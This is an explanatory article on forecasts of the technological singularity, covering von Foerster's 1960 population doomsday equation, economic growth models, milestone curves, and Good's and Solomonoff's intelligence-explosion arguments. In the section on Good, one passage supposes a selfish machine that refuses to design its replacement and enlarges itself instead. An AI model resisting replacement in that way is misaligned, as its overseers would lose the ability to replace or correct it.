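# Forecasts of when machine or hybrid minds will overtake biological ones, and whether the date can be predicted

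## What is being forecast and how a forecast is stated

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which minds greater than human ones drive change, so that human affairs no longer continue as we know them. Those minds could be electronic, running on computing hardware, or hybrid, with a biological brain doing part of the thinking and closely connected machines doing the rest. Scientists, novelists and professional forecasters have predicted dates for the singularity since 1960, and several have already passed.

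The word "singularity" entered the subject in Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958), a memoir of his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human life could not go on in its familiar form. He did not say when the conversation took place, who used the word, or when the singularity might come, and he did not mention thinking machines. Ulam judged most of von Neumann's guesses about politics before the Second World War, and about the fighting during it, "amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann thought a new calamity was extremely likely and close at hand, but none came. Ulam wondered whether game theory had given his friend too rational a picture of how history unfolds.

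### Three meanings of "singularity"

Later writers used the word "singularity" in many senses. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine. One of them, the moment when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, is almost the reverse of the usual idea. He found that most uses fall into three groups.

Some writers forecast runaway growth, in which better technology helps people make still better technology, so change keeps speeding up. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of this view. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described a strong version of it, in which technology follows curves smooth enough to predict fairly precisely when particular inventions, including AI, will arrive.

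Others mean the arrival of minds superior to ours. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The process behind such an explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI, is now called recursive self-improvement. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described superhuman intellect as the essence of the singularity. He thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, which by itself would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

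The singularity has also been defined as a limit on foresight. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the chess computer Deep Blue. He argued that you can't predict its moves unless you play at its level, and that likewise nobody can predict what a superhuman mind will do without being at least as intelligent. *Singularity* (Vinge, 1998) takes a milder position, claiming that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that the progress which follows would be "qualitatively less understandable" than any in the past. Vinge was answering critics whose comments Hanson (1998) had collected in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. One of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, thought it a mistake to build unpredictability into the definition, since it would then be unclear whether a singularity had happened if superhuman minds arrived and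 people could still predict a good deal about what came next. He added that anyone who believed the future beyond that point to be unknowable would have no reason to try to steer towards a good one.

The mild forms of these ideas support one another, but Yudkowsky pointed out in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute post that the strong forms conflict. Someone who extends today's hardware trend to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, is predicting what the foresight view says can't be predicted, and is also assuming that superhuman designers will work no faster than human ones. The ideas also differ in what would make a forecast come true. Growth can be measured, and tests of ability would reveal superior minds, but a limit on foresight depends on how much a given observer understands. That limit concerns what happens after superior minds arrive, which is a separate question from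 when they arrive. For example, a person who can't guess a chess program's next move can still follow the ratings of chess programs and estimate the year in which one will beat the world champion.

The word "singularity" has been used loosely in 2026. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July, "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*). On another podcast, released on 6 December, he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reported the second remark and noted that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold. Between the two remarks, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published a speech in *Import AI 477* (2026) in which he had told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun, meaning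 a general speeding-up of science. Altman's two statements contradict each other if they refer to the same event, but without a definition nobody can tell whether they do.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Runaway growth can be exponential or hyperbolic, and the two lead to very different forecasts. In exponential growth, a quantity takes the same time to double each time. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

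In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers quotes an example of hyperbolic growth that Yudkowsky published in 1996. Suppose that AI systems as able as human engineers design computer chips, and that each doubling of chip speed takes them two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run on chips twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and the one after that three months. The table compares this with a steady doubling every two years.

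| Speed (start = 1) | Years to reach it, exponential growth | Years to reach it, hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 3.75 |
| 32 | 10 | 3.875 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 3.996 |

The total time in the hyperbolic column never exceeds four years, however many doublings are added. At year four the formula gives infinity, which mathematicians call a singularity. Exponential growth stays finite at every date, so a forecaster who assumes it needs a separate threshold, such as the computing power of a brain, to single out a year. The two columns agree over the first doubling, and with rough data it may take several more doublings to tell which kind of growth is under way. Growth that will later level off can also look exponential at first.

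The type of growth depends on how much a quantity's growth speeds up as the quantity increases. Sandberg reviewed the case of knowledge, where growth is exponential if doubling the stock of knowledge doubles the amount that people add each year. If it more than doubles that amount, the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Economists have tended to choose equations that exclude the infinite case because they consider infinite knowledge in finite time impossible. Sandberg thought this too hasty, because a formula can fit the present and the near future well and fail only close to the infinite date. He quoted Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who had studied such growth in population and economic data and regarded these infinities as idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Chalmers likewise accepted that physical limits would eventually stop progress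 in chip design, though probably far above the human level.

If that is right, a hyperbolic formula must stop working by the date it gives. A forecaster cannot learn from that date whether superhuman machines or an ordinary slowdown will follow. Yudkowsky based his own 1996 estimate of a singularity by 2021 on hardware trends, and he later marked the article containing it obsolete.

### Three routes past the human mind

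Designed AI is software that engineers write or train without copying any particular brain. Chalmers distinguished three levels of it: AI at least as intelligent as an average human, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and superintelligence, which he placed as far above the best human as the best human is above a mouse. The transition runs from the lowest level to the highest, and a forecaster can attach the date to any step, so "human-level AI" is ambiguous. Forecasters often use it to mean AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people, which is a much higher bar than Chalmers's average human. It is also unsettled how long the transition would last. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, contrasted a soft takeoff, which takes years and leaves people arguing over when it began and ended, with a hard takeoff, which might be over in less than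 100 hours and give no obvious warning. Only a hard takeoff would have a definite date.

To emulate a particular brain, engineers would scan its structure, build a working model from the scan and run it on a computer. Chalmers required the model to reproduce the brain's internal processes in enough detail to give roughly the same behaviour. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block had argued that such a copy might still have no mind. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a system that acts superintelligently will transform the world whether or not it has a mind. The first working emulation of an ordinary person would have only an ordinary person's abilities, so the transition would come later, as emulations became faster and more numerous. Sandberg expected extremely rapid growth once minds can be copied. Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity"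 for a mind that is merely fast, and doubted that speed would take it very far. He asked whether a dog's mind, given a thousand years, would arrive at a single human insight. Forecasters who share his doubt will put the transition later than the first fast emulation.

On the hybrid route, people remain part of the superior mind. Vinge called the work towards this "intelligence amplification", which means raising human ability by joining people more closely to computers. He thought it was very likely easier than pure AI, because building on the human brain doesn't require first working out what a mind is. In 1993 he guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test in existence. This kind of transition is hard to date because it comes in small steps, and many of the people taking them don't think of their work as amplifying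 intelligence. Vinge's end point was the stage at which users "may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent", and reasonable people may disagree for decades about whether it has been reached. A forecaster would also have to specify how closely people and computers must be joined, to exclude cases such as a scholar using a search engine.

### How forecasters state a date

A forecast needs an event that people could recognise if it happened. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive during 2027. They defined the event as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also forecasts "top-expert-dominating AI", which would be at least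 as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and one person can have different medians for different events. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Eli Lifland's medians in April 2025 as 2030 for AI that is superhuman at coding and 2031 for top-expert-dominating AI.

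A forecast that gives only a year doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, but he didn't say how unlikely he thought those outcomes were. Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, and put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half, which gives a rough probability for one date. A complete forecast divides the probability among all future years and the possibility that it never happens. People who want a single year from it usually quote either the median or the mode, which is the most probable single year. The two can differ, as this invented forecast shows.

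| Time of arrival | Chance of arrival then | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Year 2 | 20% | 30% |
| Year 3 | 15% | 45% |
| Year 4 | 12% | 57% |
| Years 5–10 | 18% (3% a year) | 75% |
| Years 11–30 | 15% (under 1% a year) | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | |

The most likely year is year 2, but the median is year 4, when the running total of the probabilities first passes one half. The median is later because the event cannot happen before now but may be decades away, and those late possibilities push the median back without changing the most likely year. The forecaster gives even the most likely year only a 20% chance.

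*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a real example. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported that the median of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The team kept the story in 2027 because it was still his most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". In an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland recalled that basically the whole team saw 2027 as at or near the most likely year. Several newspapers later compared the old most likely year with new medians, as the AI Futures Project complained. The same comparison in the invented table would show a two-year delay, from year 2 to year 4, although the forecaster has changed no numbers.

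Most forecasts carry a condition, whether or not the forecaster states it. Chalmers added "absent defeaters" to each step of his argument, meaning unless disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops capable minds from building better ones. He limited what counts as a defeater, because counting anything that might prevent a singularity as one would have made his conclusion nearly empty. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that they had been unclear about what their forecasts assumed. Their supporting documents had implied an allowance for political slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. Since August 2026 they have forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible. The November forecast for 2027 likewise assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

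The condition attached to a forecast can matter as much as the date. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of some event by 2029 if nobody slows development, and also sees a 30% chance of a slowdown severe enough to rule that date out. The overall chance of the event by 2029 is then 70% of 50%, or 35%, so the forecaster's median date without the condition is later than 2029. If the slowdown happens, the event won't occur by 2029, but the conditional forecast will be neither right nor wrong because its condition wasn't met.

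## The 1960 forecast of a singularity on 13 November 2026

In the earliest of these forecasts, *Doomsday*, an article in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the human population would "approach infinity" on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They stated this condition in the subtitle. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. The article doesn't discuss thinking machines, but it matters here because economists later used the same kind of equation, and most of those who expect growth to take off again expect AI to cause it.

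### Why more people might mean faster growth

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they compete for food, and then their numbers level off. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that creatures able to communicate can avoid this slowdown. In their game-theoretic terms, flies play against one another, whereas people form coalitions until humanity is in effect one player with nature as its opponent. Each new person then strengthens the coalition, so a larger population can support itself better than a smaller one. DeGeurin (2026) pointed out in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* that this broke with Thomas Malthus, who had expected population to outrun food. Von Foerster assumed that human ingenuity would keep people fed, so food shortages would not slow growth.

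In the equation, the growth rate per person (births minus deaths) rises almost in proportion to the population, N. If it rises exactly in proportion, the equation is

dN/dt = aN²

where a is a constant. N appears twice because more people have more children, and because each person's contribution to growth is also larger in a larger population. In ordinary exponential growth N appears only once.

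To see why this reaches infinity, look at 1/N instead of N. The rate of change of 1/N is −(1/N²) × dN/dt, and putting in aN² for dN/dt leaves just −a. So 1/N falls in a straight line:

1/N = 1/N₀ − at

Here N₀ is the population at the start. Since 1/N falls in a straight line, it reaches zero after 1/(aN₀) years, at which point N is infinite. The growth rate at the start is aN₀, so the time left is one divided by the current growth rate. For a population growing at 1.5% a year, the time left is 1/0.015, or about 67 years. Counting from 1960, that gives 2027.

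As in Yudkowsky's chip example, each doubling takes half the remaining time, here about 34 of the 67 years, then 17, and so on. In *Doomsday Revisited*, the physicist Brandon Carter (2022) described the same regularity in terms of people, noting that each doubling in the history of our species has involved roughly the same number of them, of the order of ten billion. The number stays roughly the same because each period has twice the population but lasts half as long.

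### The data and the exact day

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and threw out figures that seemed to be copied from one another. They then looked for the curve that came closest to all the points. It was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The points lay about 7% from the curve on average (as a root mean square), which is remarkably close for a formula with three fitted numbers and two millennia of history to cover. The exponent of 0.99 means that growth was very nearly of the aN² kind. They added that Charlemagne, using the evidence of his own time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

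The article makes a small error in giving the doubling time as 0.445 of the time remaining, since its own equation, with an exponent of 0.99, yields 0.503. The formula also fails badly for the distant past. The three ran it backwards to find "Adam", the date when the population was one, and got 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They remarked good-humouredly that the assumption of communicating people loses its meaning that far back.

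The stated error on the date was 5.5 years either way, so the range runs from the middle of 2021 to the middle of 2032. The data could not single out a day. The figure 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but a hundredth of a year is almost four days, and any of them would have fit. The population biologist Joel Cohen told *Newsweek* that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the date "was a joke" (Gibbs 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). The 5.5-year margin is also too narrow, because it reflects only how loosely the old estimates fix the date if the curve is right and leaves out the chance that the curve is wrong.

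### What the population did

The table sets the formula's values beside United Nations estimates of the actual population.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96.3 | 8.2 |

The forecast is too high even allowing for its error range. Moving doomsday to 2032, the late end of that range, and keeping the other numbers the same still gives about 25 billion people for 2025.

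Several people who looked back at the forecast this autumn credited it with a long run of success. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its projections were relatively accurate until about 1993, halfway to the predicted date. The mathematician Brad Willms observed in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was ahead of the forecast at that point.

That makes the formula look better than it was. Its growth rate in any year is 0.99 divided by the years remaining, which comes to 1.6% in 1965, 2.1% in 1980, 2.7% in 1990 and 53% in 2025. Real growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and had fallen below the formula's rate by 1980. But the earlier fast growth had put the population more than 10% above the forecast, and the formula's total didn't catch up until the mid-1990s. So for about fifteen years the totals looked roughly right even though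 growth was no longer accelerating. The growth rate therefore shows earlier than the total whether a forecast of this type is failing.

Birth rates have fallen since the forecast. Hart's *News just in* (2026) reports 32 births a year per thousand people in 1960 and 16 now, and about five children per woman then and 2.2 now. The population took 48 years to grow from two billion to four and another 48 to grow from four to eight, so growth has slowed to exponential and is still slowing. Demographers expect the population to peak at about 10.3 billion late this century. Some think births have fallen further than Hart's average suggests. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reported an analysis that found humanity is probably already having too few children to replace itself, for the first time.

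Von Foerster and his colleagues had treated the growth rate as a reflection of the standard of living, so that people who lived better would multiply faster. After 1960, people lived better but had fewer children. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, presenting research done with Patrick Norrick, attributes the decline to modern life itself, which makes it easy to have no children and hard to have a third (*Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, 2026). If he is right, the feedback in the 1960 equation now has the opposite sign. Today's population grows by a little under 1% a year, so the rule of one over the growth rate puts infinity more than a century away, and the date is receding.

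### Whether anyone believed it

The three authors plainly didn't expect infinitely many people. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve: "They will be squeezed to death." But they ended by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. They calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family. They thought this would be extraordinarily difficult, but the birth rate later halved without any central control. Cohen complained to *Newsweek* that von Foerster left out the possibility of people choosing smaller families, which applies to the equation but not to the article as a whole.

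It is harder to tell how much of the rest was a joke. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and found that he had trained as a magician and never admitted to a trick. Von Foerster defended the article in the letters pages of *Science*. When the journal sent him a spoof reply, he took it for criticism, wrote a scathing answer, and had to revise it in a hurry. MacEachern nevertheless reads the article as serious cybernetics, since a species clever enough to escape famine and disease, which used to regulate its numbers, has to regulate them itself.

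*Science* published another article on the subject this autumn, Javier Birchenall's *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. According to the complexity scientist Luis Rocha, Birchenall credited the model with originality and early successes and recorded its failure, but missed its humour. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, draws on conversations with von Foerster, who wanted to show that it is hopeless to project a fixed model onto a system that adapts, and to prod people into acting before the planet's limits forced them to.

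Rocha's testimony discredits the date but not the hypothesis that human populations grow faster the larger they are. That hypothesis was proposed seriously and tested against data. It held for a very long time but stopped holding within a decade or so of publication.

### How the equation moved into economics

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer split von Foerster's single feedback into two links. First, each person has a small chance of inventing something useful, and everyone can use the invention, so technology improves faster when there are more people. Second, in a poor farming world, better technology feeds more people, and the population grows until the gain is used up. The two links give dN/dt = aN² again.

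Only the second link broke in the 1960s. More wealth no longer leads to more people, though more people may still produce more ideas. In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander suggested that AI might repair the loop by turning money directly into researchers. A company can buy computers and run AI scientists on them within months, while a human scientist takes about 25 years to raise and train. If the AI scientists' discoveries bring in enough money to buy more computers, growth could accelerate again without extra births.

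The repair works only if AI takes over nearly all of the research. Suppose that it does 90% of the steps at no cost in time and people still do the rest. Research then goes ten times faster, which is a great deal, but after that the number of people sets the limit again. (Whether AI already speeds up its own development in this way is the subject of the November 2026 dispute over superintelligence in 2027.)

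### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson modelled two million years of estimated world output as a series of periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last. He doubted that history follows one smooth accelerating curve.

| Mode | Doubling time of output | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|
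| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

The world economy as a whole has never doubled in 6.3 years. Hanson's model treats the present economy as a mixture of farming and industry that is still approaching the full industrial growth rate.

Another jump of the same size would cut the doubling time to between nine and sixteen days. Each mode had multiplied output by a few hundred before the next arrived, which Hanson thought "weakly" suggested a new mode within the next century. The caution is warranted, since the pattern rests on two transitions. The scheme avoids the worst feature of von Foerster's equation because it contains no infinity, but it doesn't give a year.

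Hanson later argued, in *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), that machines that could replace human workers were the most likely cause of such a jump. For an economy to double in two weeks, its power stations, chip factories and mines must double in two weeks as well. Machines would have to build and run all of these, and build more machines, with almost no waiting for people, which is far more than doubling the productivity of every programmer and lawyer.

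### Roodman's random growth

David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, returned to the single accelerating curve but added randomness. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) uses estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Unlike von Foerster's fixed curve, around which the data scatter, Roodman's model allows a plague or a good century to change the size of the economy and therefore its later course. He ran the model forward many times from 2019 to see how much the results varied. In the median run, output became infinite in 2047.

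Roodman didn't take this literally. He thought AI was the most likely way for the old pattern to resume, and he regarded the infinity as a sign that the human economy is unstable. When he added natural resources that production uses up to the model, the economy could collapse as well as explode. He also found that growth in recent decades had been slower than he expected from the model, the same warning sign seen in population growth around 1980.

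For the 2047 date to be correct, world growth would have to rise from about 3% a year now to 10%, then 30%, and keep rising. AI would have to become labour that investors can multiply as freely as they build factories, and it would have to start visibly affecting output within a few years.

Hanson and Roodman both rely on weak early data. Nobody recorded output in 5000 BCE, so the figures are mostly guesses at population multiplied by guesses at subsistence income per person. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that such numbers can't show whether growth accelerated steadily over ten thousand years or stayed slow until one sudden change, the Industrial Revolution. If there was one sudden change, the curve provides no evidence about whether or when another will come.

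### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize in economics for work on climate change, circulated *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* in 2015 and published it in 2021. He asked what an economy would look like in the years before growth took off, and whether the United States looked like that, instead of extending a curve.

In his account, the outcome depends on how easily computing can replace other things. Computing gets cheaper very fast. If consumers respond by spending a growing share of their money on it, the fast-improving part of the economy comes to dominate and overall growth rises. If they spend the savings on services such as haircuts and nursing care instead, the slow-improving parts dominate and growth stays low. Production works similarly. Where machines easily replace workers, the share of income going to owners of capital climbs towards 100%, and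 the economy can grow as fast as machines can build machines, but where machines need workers beside them, the supply of workers limits growth.

Each case would show up in ordinary statistics, and most of Nordhaus's tests came out against a singularity. Productivity growth, for example, was not accelerating. Two trends did point towards a singularity, as capital's share of income had risen and computers and software made up a growing part of capital. But these trends were so slow that he projected the economy would take about a century to reach the threshold, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

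Nordhaus's study is the best placed of the economic studies to catch a failure early, because it looks at rates and shares, which change before totals do. But its data end before companies began to use large language models, and an accelerating process may barely show in national accounts until shortly before it matters. AI would have to replace workers throughout production, instead of assisting them, to reverse his verdict. The statistics to watch would be capital's share of income and productivity growth.

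### Curves drawn through milestones

Other writers have counted major events instead of measuring population and output. For *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, gathered thirteen lists of turning points and condensed them into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. The gaps between milestones shrink from billions of years to decades.

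Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar of long-run history, fitted a hyperbola to that series in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018). His formula for the number of milestones per year is 2.054/(2029 − t), where t is again the year. This puts the singularity in 2029. A fit to a second list, drawn up independently by the physicist Alexander Panov, puts it in 2027. Both fits are almost perfect, and both dates are within three years of von Foerster's.

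The formula makes each gap about half of the time left, as with the population doublings. From Modis's last milestone, around 1995, the next should therefore have come in about 2012, another in 2020 and a third in 2024, each as important as the taming of fire. Candidates are easy to name because whoever makes the list decides what counts, and recent events seem more important than remote ones. Lists made by different people tend to share this bias, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Even Korotayev expected change to begin slowing after 2029, not to explode then.

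Modis rejected the hyperbola drawn through his own data. He argued that things that grow in nature follow an S-shaped curve, which rises faster and faster, then slows and flattens as it nears a limit. The first half of such a curve is easy to mistake for endless growth. In 2002 he fitted both an exponential curve and an S-curve to the milestones. He preferred the S-curve, which implied that the pace of change had already peaked and would decline. He repeated the case in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). His argument fits what happened to population rather well. As a forecast about technology, however, it also depends on which events people agree to call milestones, and someone who includes the AI systems of the past few years will find no decline.

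## Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine before 2000

I. J. Good reasoned from what a sufficiently able machine could do, whereas von Foerster and the economists after him extended curves of past growth. Good had broken German codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and the two had talked there about machine intelligence and automatic chess. In a 1996 interview with the statistician David Banks, Good said two things had provoked him to write at length about machine intelligence. One was a book by the psychologist Donald Hebb, and the other was the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network he assessed for IBM.

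### From one better machine to an explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument that follows is short:

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is far better at it than any person.
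3. People managed to design the first machine, so a better designer can improve on it.
4. The improved machine designs a still better one, and so on. This is the "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

The steps in Good's argument before the last follow mostly from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. The last step, the explosion, also requires each machine to find a further improvement that is large and quick enough to keep the process going, and someone to build what it designs. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In a note to *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he defined "explosive" development as far faster than any science had ever seen, which doesn't require infinite or even endless improvement.

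Good also considered how the process might fail to start. A selfish machine might refuse to design its replacement, but he answered that it could enlarge and improve itself instead. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could "fairly probably" get ultraintelligence for double the cost. In his 1962 version of this argument, he started with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but going from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton would add only a small percentage. He gave no evidence for these cost estimates. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds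 on" that it doesn't.

The argument doesn't imply a date for the first ultraintelligent machine. It would be just as strong or weak whether people built the machine in 1980 or in 2500.

### Good's dates and his reasons for them

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The forecast appears in his paper's conclusions, which he described as primarily his opinions. He had already named earlier dates, and he later named another.

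| Written | Event | When Good expected it |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful" artificial brain | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 (1972 to 1989) |
| 1962 | A machine that can redesign itself, followed by an explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not before 2000 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

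Good's reasons were mostly about hardware. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) he expected electronic parts to run perhaps a million times as fast as brain cells within ten years, and to be small and cheap. He added that engineers can choose what to try, unlike evolution, which worked blindly. He saw the large number of neurons in the cortex as a reason to doubt an early date. By 1965 he also expected that people and computers working closely together would achieve enough by about 1980 to persuade donors to give large grants.

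These reasons don't establish a particular year, and some of them count against his forecast. Good estimated that simulating a brain at ten dollars per neuron would cost a hundred billion dollars, and doubted that anyone would provide more than about £100 million, a few hundred times less. His estimate assumed ten billion neurons, but the brain has about 86 billion. He was sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, but commercial processors first ran at that rate in 2000.

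No ultraintelligent machine existed by the end of the century. That alone is weak evidence against Good's judgement, because a forecaster who calls something more probable than not may still think there is nearly an even chance it won't happen. The range Good gave in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) is harder to excuse, since it ended in 2004. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original texts of many early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, read that range as a retreat from the earlier dates.

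Good predicted the machine's design more accurately than its date. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn through positive and negative reinforcement and handle ordinary language with great ease, without its designers first having to solve the problems of meaning. This describes the leading systems of 2026 fairly well, except that he hoped to connect the neurons with tiny radio transmitters.

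Good opened the 1965 paper by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early, but late in life he changed his mind. In biographical notes from 1998, which Barrat quotes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", and gave no new date.

### What Simon and Minsky promised

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually cite a 1965 book for the sentence, which would put the deadline in 1985, but Muehlhauser quotes it from a 1960 text, so the deadline was 1980.

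He also thinks people exaggerate Simon's claim. In the same passage, Simon predicted that people would keep many jobs, including work on rough ground, face-to-face service work and some kinds of problem solving. But his reason was comparative advantage, the principle that each worker should do what they are relatively best at. A machine that could do every job might still be more useful in some jobs than in others. The passage therefore softens Simon's forecast about employment but doesn't change his technical claim, which was wrong.

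The prediction attributed to Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, is more doubtful. In *Life* magazine in 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, or by 1978 at the latest. The prediction also gave a timetable for Good's explosion, in which the machine would educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that.

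Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal, which Muehlhauser could not find. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in the article, said that many of the article's quotations were made up or taken badly out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky's undisputed statements are less exact but still confident. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence "will be substantially solved".

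Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was less hopeful. In 1961 he pointed out that a computer can imitate a brain only if somebody can describe the brain exactly, and nobody could. He expected much smaller components within a decade, but thought people might find it very hard to design a machine that works as the brain does. Good's dates depended heavily on components and allowed little time for design.

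### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting at which AI research got its name, turned the explosion into equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, listed the milestones he expected. They included a general theory of problem solving, a machine that can usefully work on improving itself, a machine about as capable as a person in several fields, and then machines equal to the whole community of computer scientists. His equations start when AI has reached that last stage:

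dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the research community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. The computing power a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1, and R is the yearly spending on AI researchers. In the first equation, the community grows faster when people spend more or when computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper faster when the community is larger. Solomonoff set A so that human researchers alone would double the power per dollar every four years, as he thought they were doing in 1985.

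Each quantity speeds up the other, and c becomes infinite at a finite date for any spending above zero. He called this the infinity point.

| Yearly spending, as a share of the cost of machines equal to the human community | Years to the infinity point |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.62 |
| 10% | 11.11 |
| 1% | 21.51 |

Solving the equations exactly lowers each figure by about a tenth of a year. Spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long, because the falling price of computing soon matters more than the budget.

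To get a calendar date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost a hundred billion. If prices halved every four years, the machines would cost a hundred million dollars by 2025. If people then spent ten million dollars a year, the infinity point would come about eleven years later, in 2036.

Most of the growth comes at the end. On the 10% budget, the community takes more than five years to double and nearly ten to grow tenfold. It then grows from ten times to a hundred times its original size in about one more year, during which computing has to become a hundred times cheaper. As in Hanson's two-week economy, factories would have to keep up, but the equations don't include them.

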